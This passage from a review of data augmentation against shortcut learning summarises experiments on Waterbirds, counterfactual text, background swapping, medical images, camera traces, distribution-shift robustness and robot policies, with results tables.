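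Alavi tested faulty edits on Waterbirds by pasting in a bird of the wrong type and keeping the old label. With only the background covered, making 5% of the edits faulty lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, although the formula had predicted a limit of 10%. Correcting the formula for the fact that only 21% of the training birds are waterbirds lowered the limit to 3%, which matches the results, but Alavi derived the correction after seeing the first prediction fail. In the cat and dog experiment, accuracy fell gradually as faulty edits increased, without the sharp threshold that the linear theory predicts.

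Many developers penalise a network for giving different predictions for an image and its edited copy, as AugMix does. This can make faulty edits more harmful, because when an edit swaps the bird, the penalty pushes the network to give the same answer for two different birds. With both shortcuts covered and 10% of the edits faulty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 85.9% with such a penalty and 96.9% without it. Checking 50 sampled edits of each kind was enough for the procedure to reject the bird swap every time.

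### Counterfactual text

The edits described so far change a shortcut and keep the label. Researchers working with text have also tried the opposite, changing the core feature and the label but nothing else. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked people to turn positive film reviews negative, and negative ones positive, with as few changes as possible. A revised review of a horror film is still about a horror film, so the genre appears equally often with both labels and no longer predicts either.

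Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did badly on the revised ones, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both sets did well on both and were less sensitive to words such as genre names. This is good evidence that paired edits can remove a spurious correlation, although the same editing process produced the revised reviews used for training and testing.

Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explained why the benefit often fails to carry over to other data. People tend to make the same few kinds of edit, and whatever they leave unchanged then seems irrelevant to the label. If someone changes "A good film, I laughed all the way through" to "A bad film, I laughed all the way through", "laughed" appears once with each label, so a classifier has less reason to use it, although laughter is a sensible clue. Joshi and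 He found that narrow edits could keep a model from learning such useful features and could even strengthen existing spurious correlations.

Paired edits of this kind cover every feature the editor leaves alone, including core features. Swapping backgrounds has the opposite problem, because it covers only what the developer thought to change. Variety also helped in Alavi's experiments with text. HANS tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and is designed to expose shortcuts such as relying on shared words. Ordinary training scored 59.0% on HANS, while training on all 12 available kinds of rewrite scored 64.7%, slightly more than training on a selection of them.

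*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) describes a related method for images that does not require anyone to identify a shortcut. It searches for the regions whose removal would make the network predict a competing class, replaces them with blurred or averaged pixels, and trains the network on the altered image with the original label. A network that recognises swans only by their heads then has to learn to use the neck and wings too. The method raised a CLIP model's accuracy by 5.7 points on ImageNet and by 18 points on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R. These gains are consistent with augmentation changing which features a network learns, but we cannot tell from either dataset which shortcuts the network stopped using.

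### Exact edits, generated edits and group labels

Alavi compared edits with three methods that don't alter images: GroupDRO, Just Train Twice (JTT) and deep feature reweighting (DFR). JTT trains a network briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. DFR keeps an ordinary network's features and retrains only the final layer on a set with equal numbers from each group. All three methods used group labels, which record each image's shortcuts as well as its class, at least to choose the best version of the network. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the last column for Spawrious, a collection of computer-generated pictures of dog breeds in different landscapes.

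| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one landscape per breed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% |
| Exact edits from a hand-written list | 94.0% | 94.1% | – | – |
| Generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% |
| GroupDRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% |
| JTT | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% | 53.7% |
| DFR | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% |

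Exact edits gave the best results where they were possible. On UrbanCars they also avoided the Whac-A-Mole pattern, with accuracy drops of 0.5 points for misleading backgrounds and 2.1 for misleading objects. JTT nearly eliminated the drop caused by backgrounds but increased the drop caused by objects from 10.1 to 16.4 points.

These figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a developer should expect. Unlike ordinary photographs, the images in Waterbirds and UrbanCars are assembled from separate parts, so Alavi could replace the background without changing the bird or the car.

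The generated edits came from a set of AI models that compared images that were difficult for the network with ones it classified confidently, suggested what might differ, and edited the images accordingly. Finding the shortcuts was easier than making the edits. When the models only had to choose among the exact edits available for each benchmark, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was again 94.1%. The generated edits rarely damaged the main object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted background edits changed the type of background. On CelebA, where the shortcut for hair colour is gender, which a program can't easily replace as a separate part of a portrait, the method did no better than ordinary training.

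Whether a developer finds shortcuts also depends on the test. When the cat and dog pictures contained eight shortcuts, changing one rarely changed the prediction, because the other seven outweighed it. In three of five runs, a test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts. A test that measured the change in the network's score found all eight.

Retraining only the final layer takes much less computation than training on edited images from the start, and it can work almost as well if the network already computes the core feature. With exact edits, it reached 95.7% on the watermarked version of Waterbirds, where the network had first been trained on ImageNet. It reached only 19.0% on the cat and dog pictures, where the network had been trained from scratch with the shortcuts present, while training the whole network on edited images reached 71.3%. The network trained from scratch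 with the shortcuts had apparently not learned to recognise the animals well enough for a new final layer to help.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared GroupDRO, DFR and several other methods using little data and a very strong spurious correlation that was also present in the validation images. The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds edited copies of images to the training set to break the spurious correlation. Bender had earlier proposed this method, so the comparison isn't fully independent. They also found that methods such as GroupDRO and DFR are hard to use in practice because they need group labels, and that a validation set with very few exceptions to the correlation is unreliable for choosing settings.

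### Swapping backgrounds automatically

Group-based methods also need training examples that break the spurious correlation. GroupDRO, for example, can give extra weight to images of cows on sand only if the training set contains some. Replacing image backgrounds can create such examples.

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, tested this by removing all the exceptions from Waterbirds, so that every training waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Their method works in four steps:

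1. People mark which patches of a few hundred images contain the main object. For Waterbirds they marked 287.
2. A small network learns from these images to separate the object from the background in the rest of the training set.
3. An image generator fills the hole that the object leaves in each background.
4. During training, the program pastes each object onto a randomly chosen background, after resizing, moving and rotating it slightly.

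The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with and without the exceptions.

| Method | With exceptions | Without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Heavy standard augmentation | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| GroupDRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Factual and counterfactual images | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Automated background swapping | Over 92% | 92.2% |

When the training data contained no exceptions to the spurious correlation, GroupDRO and DFR did worse than ordinary training, while background swapping still worked. The factual and counterfactual method was the only other one that performed reasonably well, but it had the advantage of exact outlines of the birds.

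Heavy standard augmentation, combining mixup, CutMix and colour changes, more than halved worst-group accuracy when there were no exceptions. It also did badly on Spawrious. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that it increased the networks' reliance on backgrounds, which would fit Li and colleagues' result for CutMix on UrbanCars. They rule out the simpler explanation that the augmented networks had learned too little, because accuracy on validation images with the usual backgrounds was about the same with and without augmentation.

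The quality of the new backgrounds mattered little. Filling the holes with scrambled pixels or a plain average colour scored only about two points lower than using the image generator. Keeping the whole bird mattered more. Worst-group accuracy fell sharply when the marked patches left out parts of the bird, but barely changed when they included some of the background. In Alavi's terms, cutting off part of the bird damages the core feature, while including a little background only leaves part of the shortcut visible.

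Background swapping doesn't help when the shortcut is outside the background, and it doesn't always help with background shortcuts either. On the easiest version of Spawrious, worst-group accuracy was 89.1% with ordinary training and 88.9% with background swapping. On the hardest version, background swapping raised it from 51.3% to 64.3%, but CLIP scored 79.9% without any training on the task. CLIP's advantage did not extend to Waterbirds, where its worst-group accuracy was 31.5%.

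### Medical images and shortcuts that are hard to edit

Some shortcuts are spread through the whole image. A chest X-ray, for example, contains many signs of the patient's sex, and no simple edit would change them all while leaving signs of disease intact. Müller and Berens (2026) studied such cases without augmentation in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, and their results give some idea of how well the alternatives work.

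Researchers selected X-rays so that sex predicted whether there was fluid around the lungs in 95% of the training images, then tested the networks on images where the correlation was reversed. They measured AUROC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random image with the disease than to a random image without it. Guessing gives 50%. Networks trained in the ordinary way scored 46% on the reversed images, compared with 79% on a test set where sex and diagnosis were unrelated. The networks had therefore learned something useful about the disease, but the shortcut often outweighed it when the two conflicted. Rebalancing the training data by repeating the rarer combinations of sex and diagnosis raised the score on the reversed images to 84%.

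They also tried splitting a network's internal features into one part for the diagnosis and another for the shortcut, and penalising the network if the two were statistically related. One version of this penalty scored only 49% on its own, but 85% with rebalancing. On retinal scans with an artificial image-processing shortcut, the same combination scored 98%, compared with 90% for rebalancing alone and 74% for ordinary training.

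Rebalancing is simple and effective here, but it requires a record of each patient's sex and some training images that break the pattern. Despite the network's good scores after rebalancing, it retained information about the shortcut, and a simple classifier could still tell the patient's sex from the diagnostic features with 67% accuracy, compared with 54% when Müller and Berens added the penalty. For the retinal scans, a developer could probably also use augmentation, by applying the same image processing to random training images.

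### Camera traces

A developer can edit or label a shortcut only after noticing it. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces that people can hardly see, such as those left by JPEG compression, resizing and different cameras. These traces can predict what a photograph shows. For example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and photographs of kitchens tend to have different exposure times from photographs of birds.

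To test whether such correlations cause the problem, the researchers recompressed every ImageNet training image using one of 22 JPEG settings. They assigned each class one setting and varied the share of the class's images compressed with it. The stronger the link between class and setting, the more the compression affected the network's predictions. With a strong link, accuracy on ordinary images fell. The network also became better at identifying how an image had been resized and which company had made the camera, although neither had been part of the experiment.

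Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on ordinary ImageNet images with different augmentations. Adding blur made the networks less sensitive to compression and resizing but had little effect on sensitivity to the camera. Combining blur with colour changes and greyscale conversion greatly reduced both kinds of sensitivity. It also raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0% and on ImageNet-R from 34.5% to 37.7%, so the networks seem to have become more robust in general.

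They got a similar result with networks that had already been trained. They added one linear layer on top and trained it to hide the JPEG settings while changing the network's features as little as possible. This also made the networks less sensitive to other kinds of trace. The paper points out that this contradicts the Whac-A-Mole result.

The two results may be compatible. Compression, resizing and camera hardware all affect fine detail in an image, so an augmentation that removes the traces of one is likely to weaken those of the others. In Alavi's terms, one augmentation partly covers several shortcuts. But the background and the object beside a car have little in common, so changing one leaves the other intact. The experiments on camera traces also did not measure reliance on backgrounds or watermarks, so that reliance could have increased.

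## Do the gains reach real-world distribution shifts?

Photographs from a new camera, country or hospital differ from the training images in many ways, and nobody can list them all. Augmentation can raise accuracy on such photographs, but it often raises accuracy on ordinary test images too. A fair test therefore has to separate gains specific to the shift from general gains in accuracy.

### Effective robustness

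In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) use two networks to illustrate the problem. The first scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

They therefore compare each network with what other networks of the same ordinary accuracy usually achieve:

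effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on ordinary data)

β is a curve fitted to 78 ImageNet networks trained without special robustness techniques. The curve becomes a straight line when both accuracies are converted to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose it predicts 69% accuracy on shifted images for a network that scores 80% on ordinary ones, and 83% for a network that scores 90%. If the first network actually scores 75% on shifted images and the second 76%, their effective robustness is 75 − 69 = +6 points and 76 − 83 = −7 points.

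A technique can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both standard and shifted images. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data when the technique is added. In one test, a network had to label an object correctly in every frame of a set of nearly identical video frames. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, so ordinary training would have given better results.

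### The dispute over artificial and natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks and found that robustness to artificial changes rarely carried over to natural ones. A network's accuracy on the original ImageNet test set almost perfectly predicted its accuracy on ImageNet-v2, a newly collected set of similar photographs. Among networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNet-v2 correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions, and at −0.05 with robustness to adversarial changes.

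The table gives some of their results for ResNet-50 networks.

| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on corrupted images | Effective robustness on ImageNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 points |
| Mixup | 77.5% | 48.2% | −0.5 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 44.7% | −1.1 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.5 |
| Ordinary and repainted images | 74.6% | 47.9% | +0.6 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | 53.9% | +0.7 |
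| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 |
| Far more training images | 81.2% | 54.0% | +1.4 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together raised accuracy on corrupted images by almost 17 points but left effective robustness on ImageNet-v2 near zero. The small differences in the last column mean little, because ResNet-50s with ordinary training in the same collection ranged from −0.8 to +0.3.

Training on much larger datasets was the main exception, although the gains were small and inconsistent. The best of these networks lost 7.5 points on ImageNet-v2, compared with the 8.6 expected from its ordinary accuracy. Another network, trained on 300 million images, had an effective robustness of −0.2.

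In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) disputed the general conclusion. They collected ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, along with 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. They also assembled photographs of shopfronts, with training images from North America and test images from France, and photographs of clothes that varied in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment was hidden.

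The next table shows how much each technique changed a ResNet-50's score on the shifted images. All scores are accuracies except the clothing score, which is mean average precision, a 0-to-100 measure suited to images with several labels.

| Training | Artistic renditions | French shopfronts | Clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (score) | 36.1 | 43.3 | 55.1 |
| Pixel noise | +1.8 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
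| Repainted images | +5.4 | −2.6 | +2.0 |
| AugMix | +5.0 | +1.3 | +2.2 |
| DeepAugment | +6.1 | −2.4 | +1.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | +10.7 | – | – |
| Pretraining on ten times as many images | +1.1 | – | +3.2 |

Almost all of the 10.7-point gain on renditions is effective robustness, because accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same classes barely changed (92.1% without the augmentations and 92.0% with them). On the blurry photographs, every technique that had helped with artificial corruptions also helped, and DeepAugment with AugMix had the lowest error.

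The shopfront results were much worse. A ResNet-50's error rate rose from 27.2% in North America to 56.7% in France, and no augmentation recovered more than 1.3 points. The augmentations improved results on the shifted clothing photographs, but improved them slightly more on ordinary ones, so none of that gain came from greater robustness.

The two groups differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Taori and colleagues also tested DeepAugment with AugMix on ImageNet-R and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Hendrycks and colleagues take the results on renditions and blurry photographs as evidence that artificial benchmarks are good proxies for real conditions. Taori and colleagues give more weight to ImageNet-v2 and similar sets, where the benefit disappears.

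The pattern fits Mintun and colleagues' prediction that gains carry over to natural changes that resemble the augmentation. Renditions and blur alter texture and fine detail, as the augmentations do, but French shopfronts differ in architecture and design, which no mixture of colour changes and distortions imitates.

Extra training data also helps more when it resembles the shifted test images. Some networks in Taori and colleagues' study that were trained on far more data had an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet hardly helped. They point out that web collections such as Instagram contain drawings and paintings, which ImageNet's creators tried to exclude.

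### Augmentation, pretraining and specialised algorithms

Two larger studies compared augmentation with the main alternatives. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets. Four show simple objects in controlled variations, one contains tissue slides from several hospitals, and one contains photographs from wildlife cameras.

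They created three kinds of shift. In one, a feature such as colour predicted the label during training but not in the test. In another, some values of the feature were rare in training, and in the last they were missing altogether. No method was best throughout:

- When training contained a spurious correlation, the most consistent method was learned augmentation, which uses an image generator to change one feature, such as the hospital's staining, and keep the rest.
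- When some values were rare, pretraining on ImageNet was the most consistent.
- When some values were missing, pretraining and standard crops, flips and colour changes did best overall. But pretraining was not the best choice on the tissue slides, where augmentation did better, or on the wildlife photographs, where a change of architecture helped most.

Algorithms designed to make features independent of their source rarely did much better than ordinary augmentation. Wiles and colleagues also found that an augmentation helped when it varied something that differs between the training and test images. Colour changes were essential on two of the datasets of simple objects but lowered accuracy on the tissue slides. Ready-made augmentations did poorly when the training set was small, but pretraining and learned augmentation still helped.

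In *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained 1,330 models, focusing on pretrained networks. The table shows their results with each benchmark's usual pretrained network. The CORAL algorithm pushes features from different sources towards the same average and spread. The wildlife score is macro F1, which accounts for both missed animals and false alarms for each species and weights all species equally.

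| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Satellite images, worst region | Tissue, new hospital | Wildlife, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7% | 34.8% | 70.8% | 32.0 |
| Standard augmentation | 80.7% | 34.8% | 82.0% | 32.2 |
| Mixup | 82.6% | 36.8% | 91.8% | 32.8 |
| GroupDRO | 91.4% | 30.8% | 68.4% | 23.9 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 67.4% | 30.0% | 64.2% | 15.1 |
| CORAL | 79.4% | 31.7% | 59.5% | 32.8 |

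Augmentation made a large difference on tissue images and almost none on wildlife images. The tissue results varied between runs by about seven points for both ordinary training and standard augmentation, but the gain from mixup is too large to be due to chance. The gain on Waterbirds is harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues drew equal numbers of images from each group on that benchmark, which can raise worst-group accuracy without augmentation. Roder and Schweighofer also saw no gain on Waterbirds from heavy standard augmentation.

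Liu and colleagues then added augmentation to every method and repeated the comparison with seven pretrained networks. Averaged over the networks, the methods' scores were within about a point of each other on the tissue images. GroupDRO was the best on Waterbirds, at 88.0% compared with 82.5% for standard augmentation, but it scored only 18.0 on the wildlife photographs, about half the other methods' scores.

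The choice of pretrained network often mattered more than the choice of method. With standard augmentation throughout, the wildlife score ranged from 28.4 to 40.9 depending on the network. The methods' average scores, excluding GroupDRO, ranged only from 35.4 to 37.0. A ResNet-50 gained 8.7 points when its pretraining set grew from 1.3 million to 14 million images. This doesn't contradict Wiles and colleagues, who asked whether any pretraining on ImageNet was the best option, not which kind was better.

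No pretrained network was best on every dataset either. One pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images was the best or close to it on tissue and satellite images but the worst on wildlife photos. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising an animal depends on knowledge of whole objects, which a network gets from labelled images, while tissue and satellite images contain no single main object.

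### Targeted augmentation

Augmentation may still help at new camera locations, despite the weak results on wildlife. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) argue in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* that standard methods change the wrong features. Mirroring an image changes which way the animal faces, but animals face both ways at every camera, so this feature doesn't explain why models fail at new ones.

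Some background details in a camera's images, such as whether two or three trees stand behind the animal, are specific to that camera and don't help identify animals elsewhere. The background also shows the habitat, which is a good clue at any location because, for example, African elephants do not live in Guatemalan forests. Habitat is especially useful when an animal is blurred or half hidden. Targeted augmentation randomises the camera-specific details and keeps the habitat.

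Gao and colleagues analyse this with a linear model that has unlimited photographs from each of D cameras. Let p be the number of features that vary between cameras, and let K be the extra error from ignoring habitat altogether. The extra error, compared with the best possible linear model, is then

- at least K(1 − D/p) without augmentation, if D is smaller than p
- exactly K if the augmentation randomises the whole background
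- at most an amount that shrinks roughly as (log D)/D if it randomises only the useless details.

Suppose there are 200 cameras, 5 habitat features and 500 useless ones, and the features vary ten times as much between cameras as within one. The extra error is at least 0.60K without augmentation, exactly K with fully random backgrounds, and at most about 0.06K with targeted augmentation.

More photographs from the same 200 cameras would not help, because a model needs many different cameras to learn that the number of trees is irrelevant. Among only a few cameras, that number may happen to correlate with the habitat. Mirroring and similar augmentations have the same lower limit on error as no augmentation, because they add variety within each camera's photographs but not between cameras. In simulations with few examples, they reduced the error by preventing the model from using noise to memorise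 individual examples, but targeted augmentation usually reduced it much further.

To test the idea on real photographs, Gao and colleagues cut out the animals and pasted them onto other backgrounds from the 243 training cameras. They used only backgrounds from cameras that had photographed the same species, which roughly preserves the habitat. The macro F1 score at new cameras rose from 30.2 without augmentation to 36.5. The best of the other methods, which included RandAugment, mixup, CutMix and several specialised algorithms, reached 33.3. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any training camera gave 34.7, so keeping the habitat accounts for 1.8 points of the gain.

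The gain was also larger than the improvement at familiar cameras would predict, which makes it effective robustness. RandAugment and other generic augmentations raised performance at new cameras only about as much as performance at familiar ones would predict. This is what the sceptics predicted for the wildlife cameras.

The tissue slides differ between hospitals mostly in the colour of the stain. Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the two dyes separately, which changes the stain but not the cells' shapes. This gave 90.5% accuracy at a new hospital, compared with 75.3% for the best alternative they tried. In Wiles and colleagues' experiments, general colour changes had lowered accuracy on slides from the same collection, so it matters which colours change and how.

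The size of the tissue gain is less certain. Mixup lowered accuracy in Gao and colleagues' comparison, but Liu and colleagues reached 91.8% with mixup on the same benchmark, slightly above the targeted method's accuracy. The two groups used different training settings, and results on this benchmark vary a lot. The wildlife result is better evidence for targeting because the researchers compared two versions of the same method that differed only in whether they preserved the habitat.

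Targeted augmentation requires more knowledge than ordinary augmentation. The wildlife version needs the outline of each animal and a record of which species each camera has photographed. It also assumes that habitat will remain a good clue to species, which would be wrong for an animal that had escaped or moved into a new region.

### When improving one factor makes another worse

An average score can hide what an augmentation makes worse. For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had people compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with three typical images of its class and mark which of 16 factors differed, such as pose, background, colour or lighting.

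For each factor they calculate an error ratio:

error rate on images where the factor is unusual ÷ error rate on all images

A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. A vision transformer with 84% accuracy had ratios slightly above 2 for unusual textures, so it misclassified about a third of those images.

They then trained ResNet-50 networks, varying the strength of one augmentation at a time and keeping the other settings fixed. Colour changes made the networks less sensitive to unusual colours and brightness but more sensitive to unusual poses. Blur reduced sensitivity to texture but also increased sensitivity to pose. Random crops helped with pose and with objects partly outside the frame. The paper is inconsistent about what cropping made worse, naming unusual subtypes of a class in one place and small objects in another.

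These side effects may be weaker than they sound, because the measure is the error rate on one kind of image divided by the error rate on all images. Suppose a network misclassifies 20% of images with unusual poses and 25% of all images, a ratio of 0.80. If an augmentation lowers the overall error to 23% without changing the pose error, the ratio rises to 0.87, even though the network handles poses as well as before. The Whac-A-Mole results were hard to interpret for a similar reason, since a loss of accuracy did not always mean that a network relied more on another shortcut.

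The images also come from ImageNet's ordinary validation set, so the experiment shows which unusual images a network misclassifies but doesn't test it on images from a new source. In a wider comparison of 209 models, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that training on larger datasets improved accuracy across the factors, while CutMix, AutoAugment and other robustness techniques made no significant difference. This agrees with the results of Taori and colleagues, whose collection supplied many of the models.

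### Robots and new viewpoints

Robots that learn from recorded demonstrations also rely on spurious features. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. The demonstrations for one instruction were recorded from camera position A, and those for a second instruction from position B. When the researchers gave the robot the second instruction with the camera in position A, it carried out the first, because it had learned to choose its task by camera position. They report that carefully selected augmentation reduced such shortcuts in simulation and on real robots.

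The choice of augmentation makes a great difference. In *Beyond Viewpoint Generalization*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary image changes with additional camera views in simulated tasks such as adjusting a bottle and pressing a bell. Every training set had 50 demonstrations, all of them original in the version without augmentation and at least half of them altered in the others. The table gives the average success rate over four tasks, with 50 attempts at each.

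| Training demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Originals only | 12.5% |
| With changed perspective | 4.0% |
| With rotation | 4.5% |
| With blur | 6.0% |
| With random crops | 7.5% |
| With all four changes | 9.5% |
| With views from 20 degrees to either side | 25.5% |

Ordinary image changes did worse than no augmentation, while new viewpoints doubled the success rate. Both methods replaced the originals with altered copies, which puts any augmentation at a disadvantage, as it did in the image experiments with fixed copies. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to information about three-dimensional geometry, which changes to a flat image do not add.

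The gain probably came from a change in which features the model learned, rather than from robustness to a new viewpoint, since all of these tests used the original camera position. Models trained with several views responded more to the gripper and the objects, and less to the background. The benefit was larger when the table's texture varied at random between attempts. Views from 20 degrees to either side worked best. In a separate comparison with equal amounts of data, the success rate was 33.5% with those views and 18.0% with views from 60 degrees.

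Recording every demonstration with several cameras is expensive, so Liang and colleagues built a system that generates the extra views from a single video. On a real robot arm, training with generated views raised successes from 8 to 37 out of 60 attempts across three tasks. The trials randomised the objects' positions but again kept the camera where it had been during training.

### Does augmentation still help large pretrained models?

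The new viewpoints also raised the average success rate of π0, which had already been trained on a large collection of robot data, from 34% to 42% over 12 simulated tasks. However, these viewpoints came from additional camera recordings of the same demonstrations, which contain more information than an altered copy of an image.

For image classification, Gao and colleagues tested targeted augmentation on a large CLIP model, which they fine-tuned for each task.

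| Test | Smaller network, no augmentation | Smaller network, targeted | CLIP, no augmentation | CLIP, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, new cameras (macro F1) | 30.2 | 36.5 | 43.5 | 45.5 |
| Tissue, new hospital (accuracy) | – | 90.5% | 96.0% | 97.1% |

Augmentation still helped CLIP, but pretraining had already provided most of the improvement. CLIP without augmentation did better than the smaller network with it. On the wildlife data, the gain from augmentation fell from 6.3 points with the smaller network to 2.0 with CLIP. On the tissue data, augmentation improved CLIP by 1.1 points, which removed about a quarter of its remaining errors.

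CLIP's wildlife performance also rose by a point at familiar cameras, so part of its gain on that task was general improvement. These results come from one model and two tasks in 2023, and the largest image models are now far bigger than that model. The results are evidence that pretraining and augmentation can complement each other, but they are a weaker guide to how much augmentation would help a model from 2026.

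Fine-tuning can damage a pretrained model's robustness. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) describes how averaging CLIP's original and fine-tuned weights can preserve accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compares several newer ways to limit the damage, including one that continues CLIP's original training task on the new images. A developer could combine these methods with targeted augmentation, because they are meant to preserve what the model learned from its first, much larger dataset, while targeted augmentation adds knowledge about the new task.
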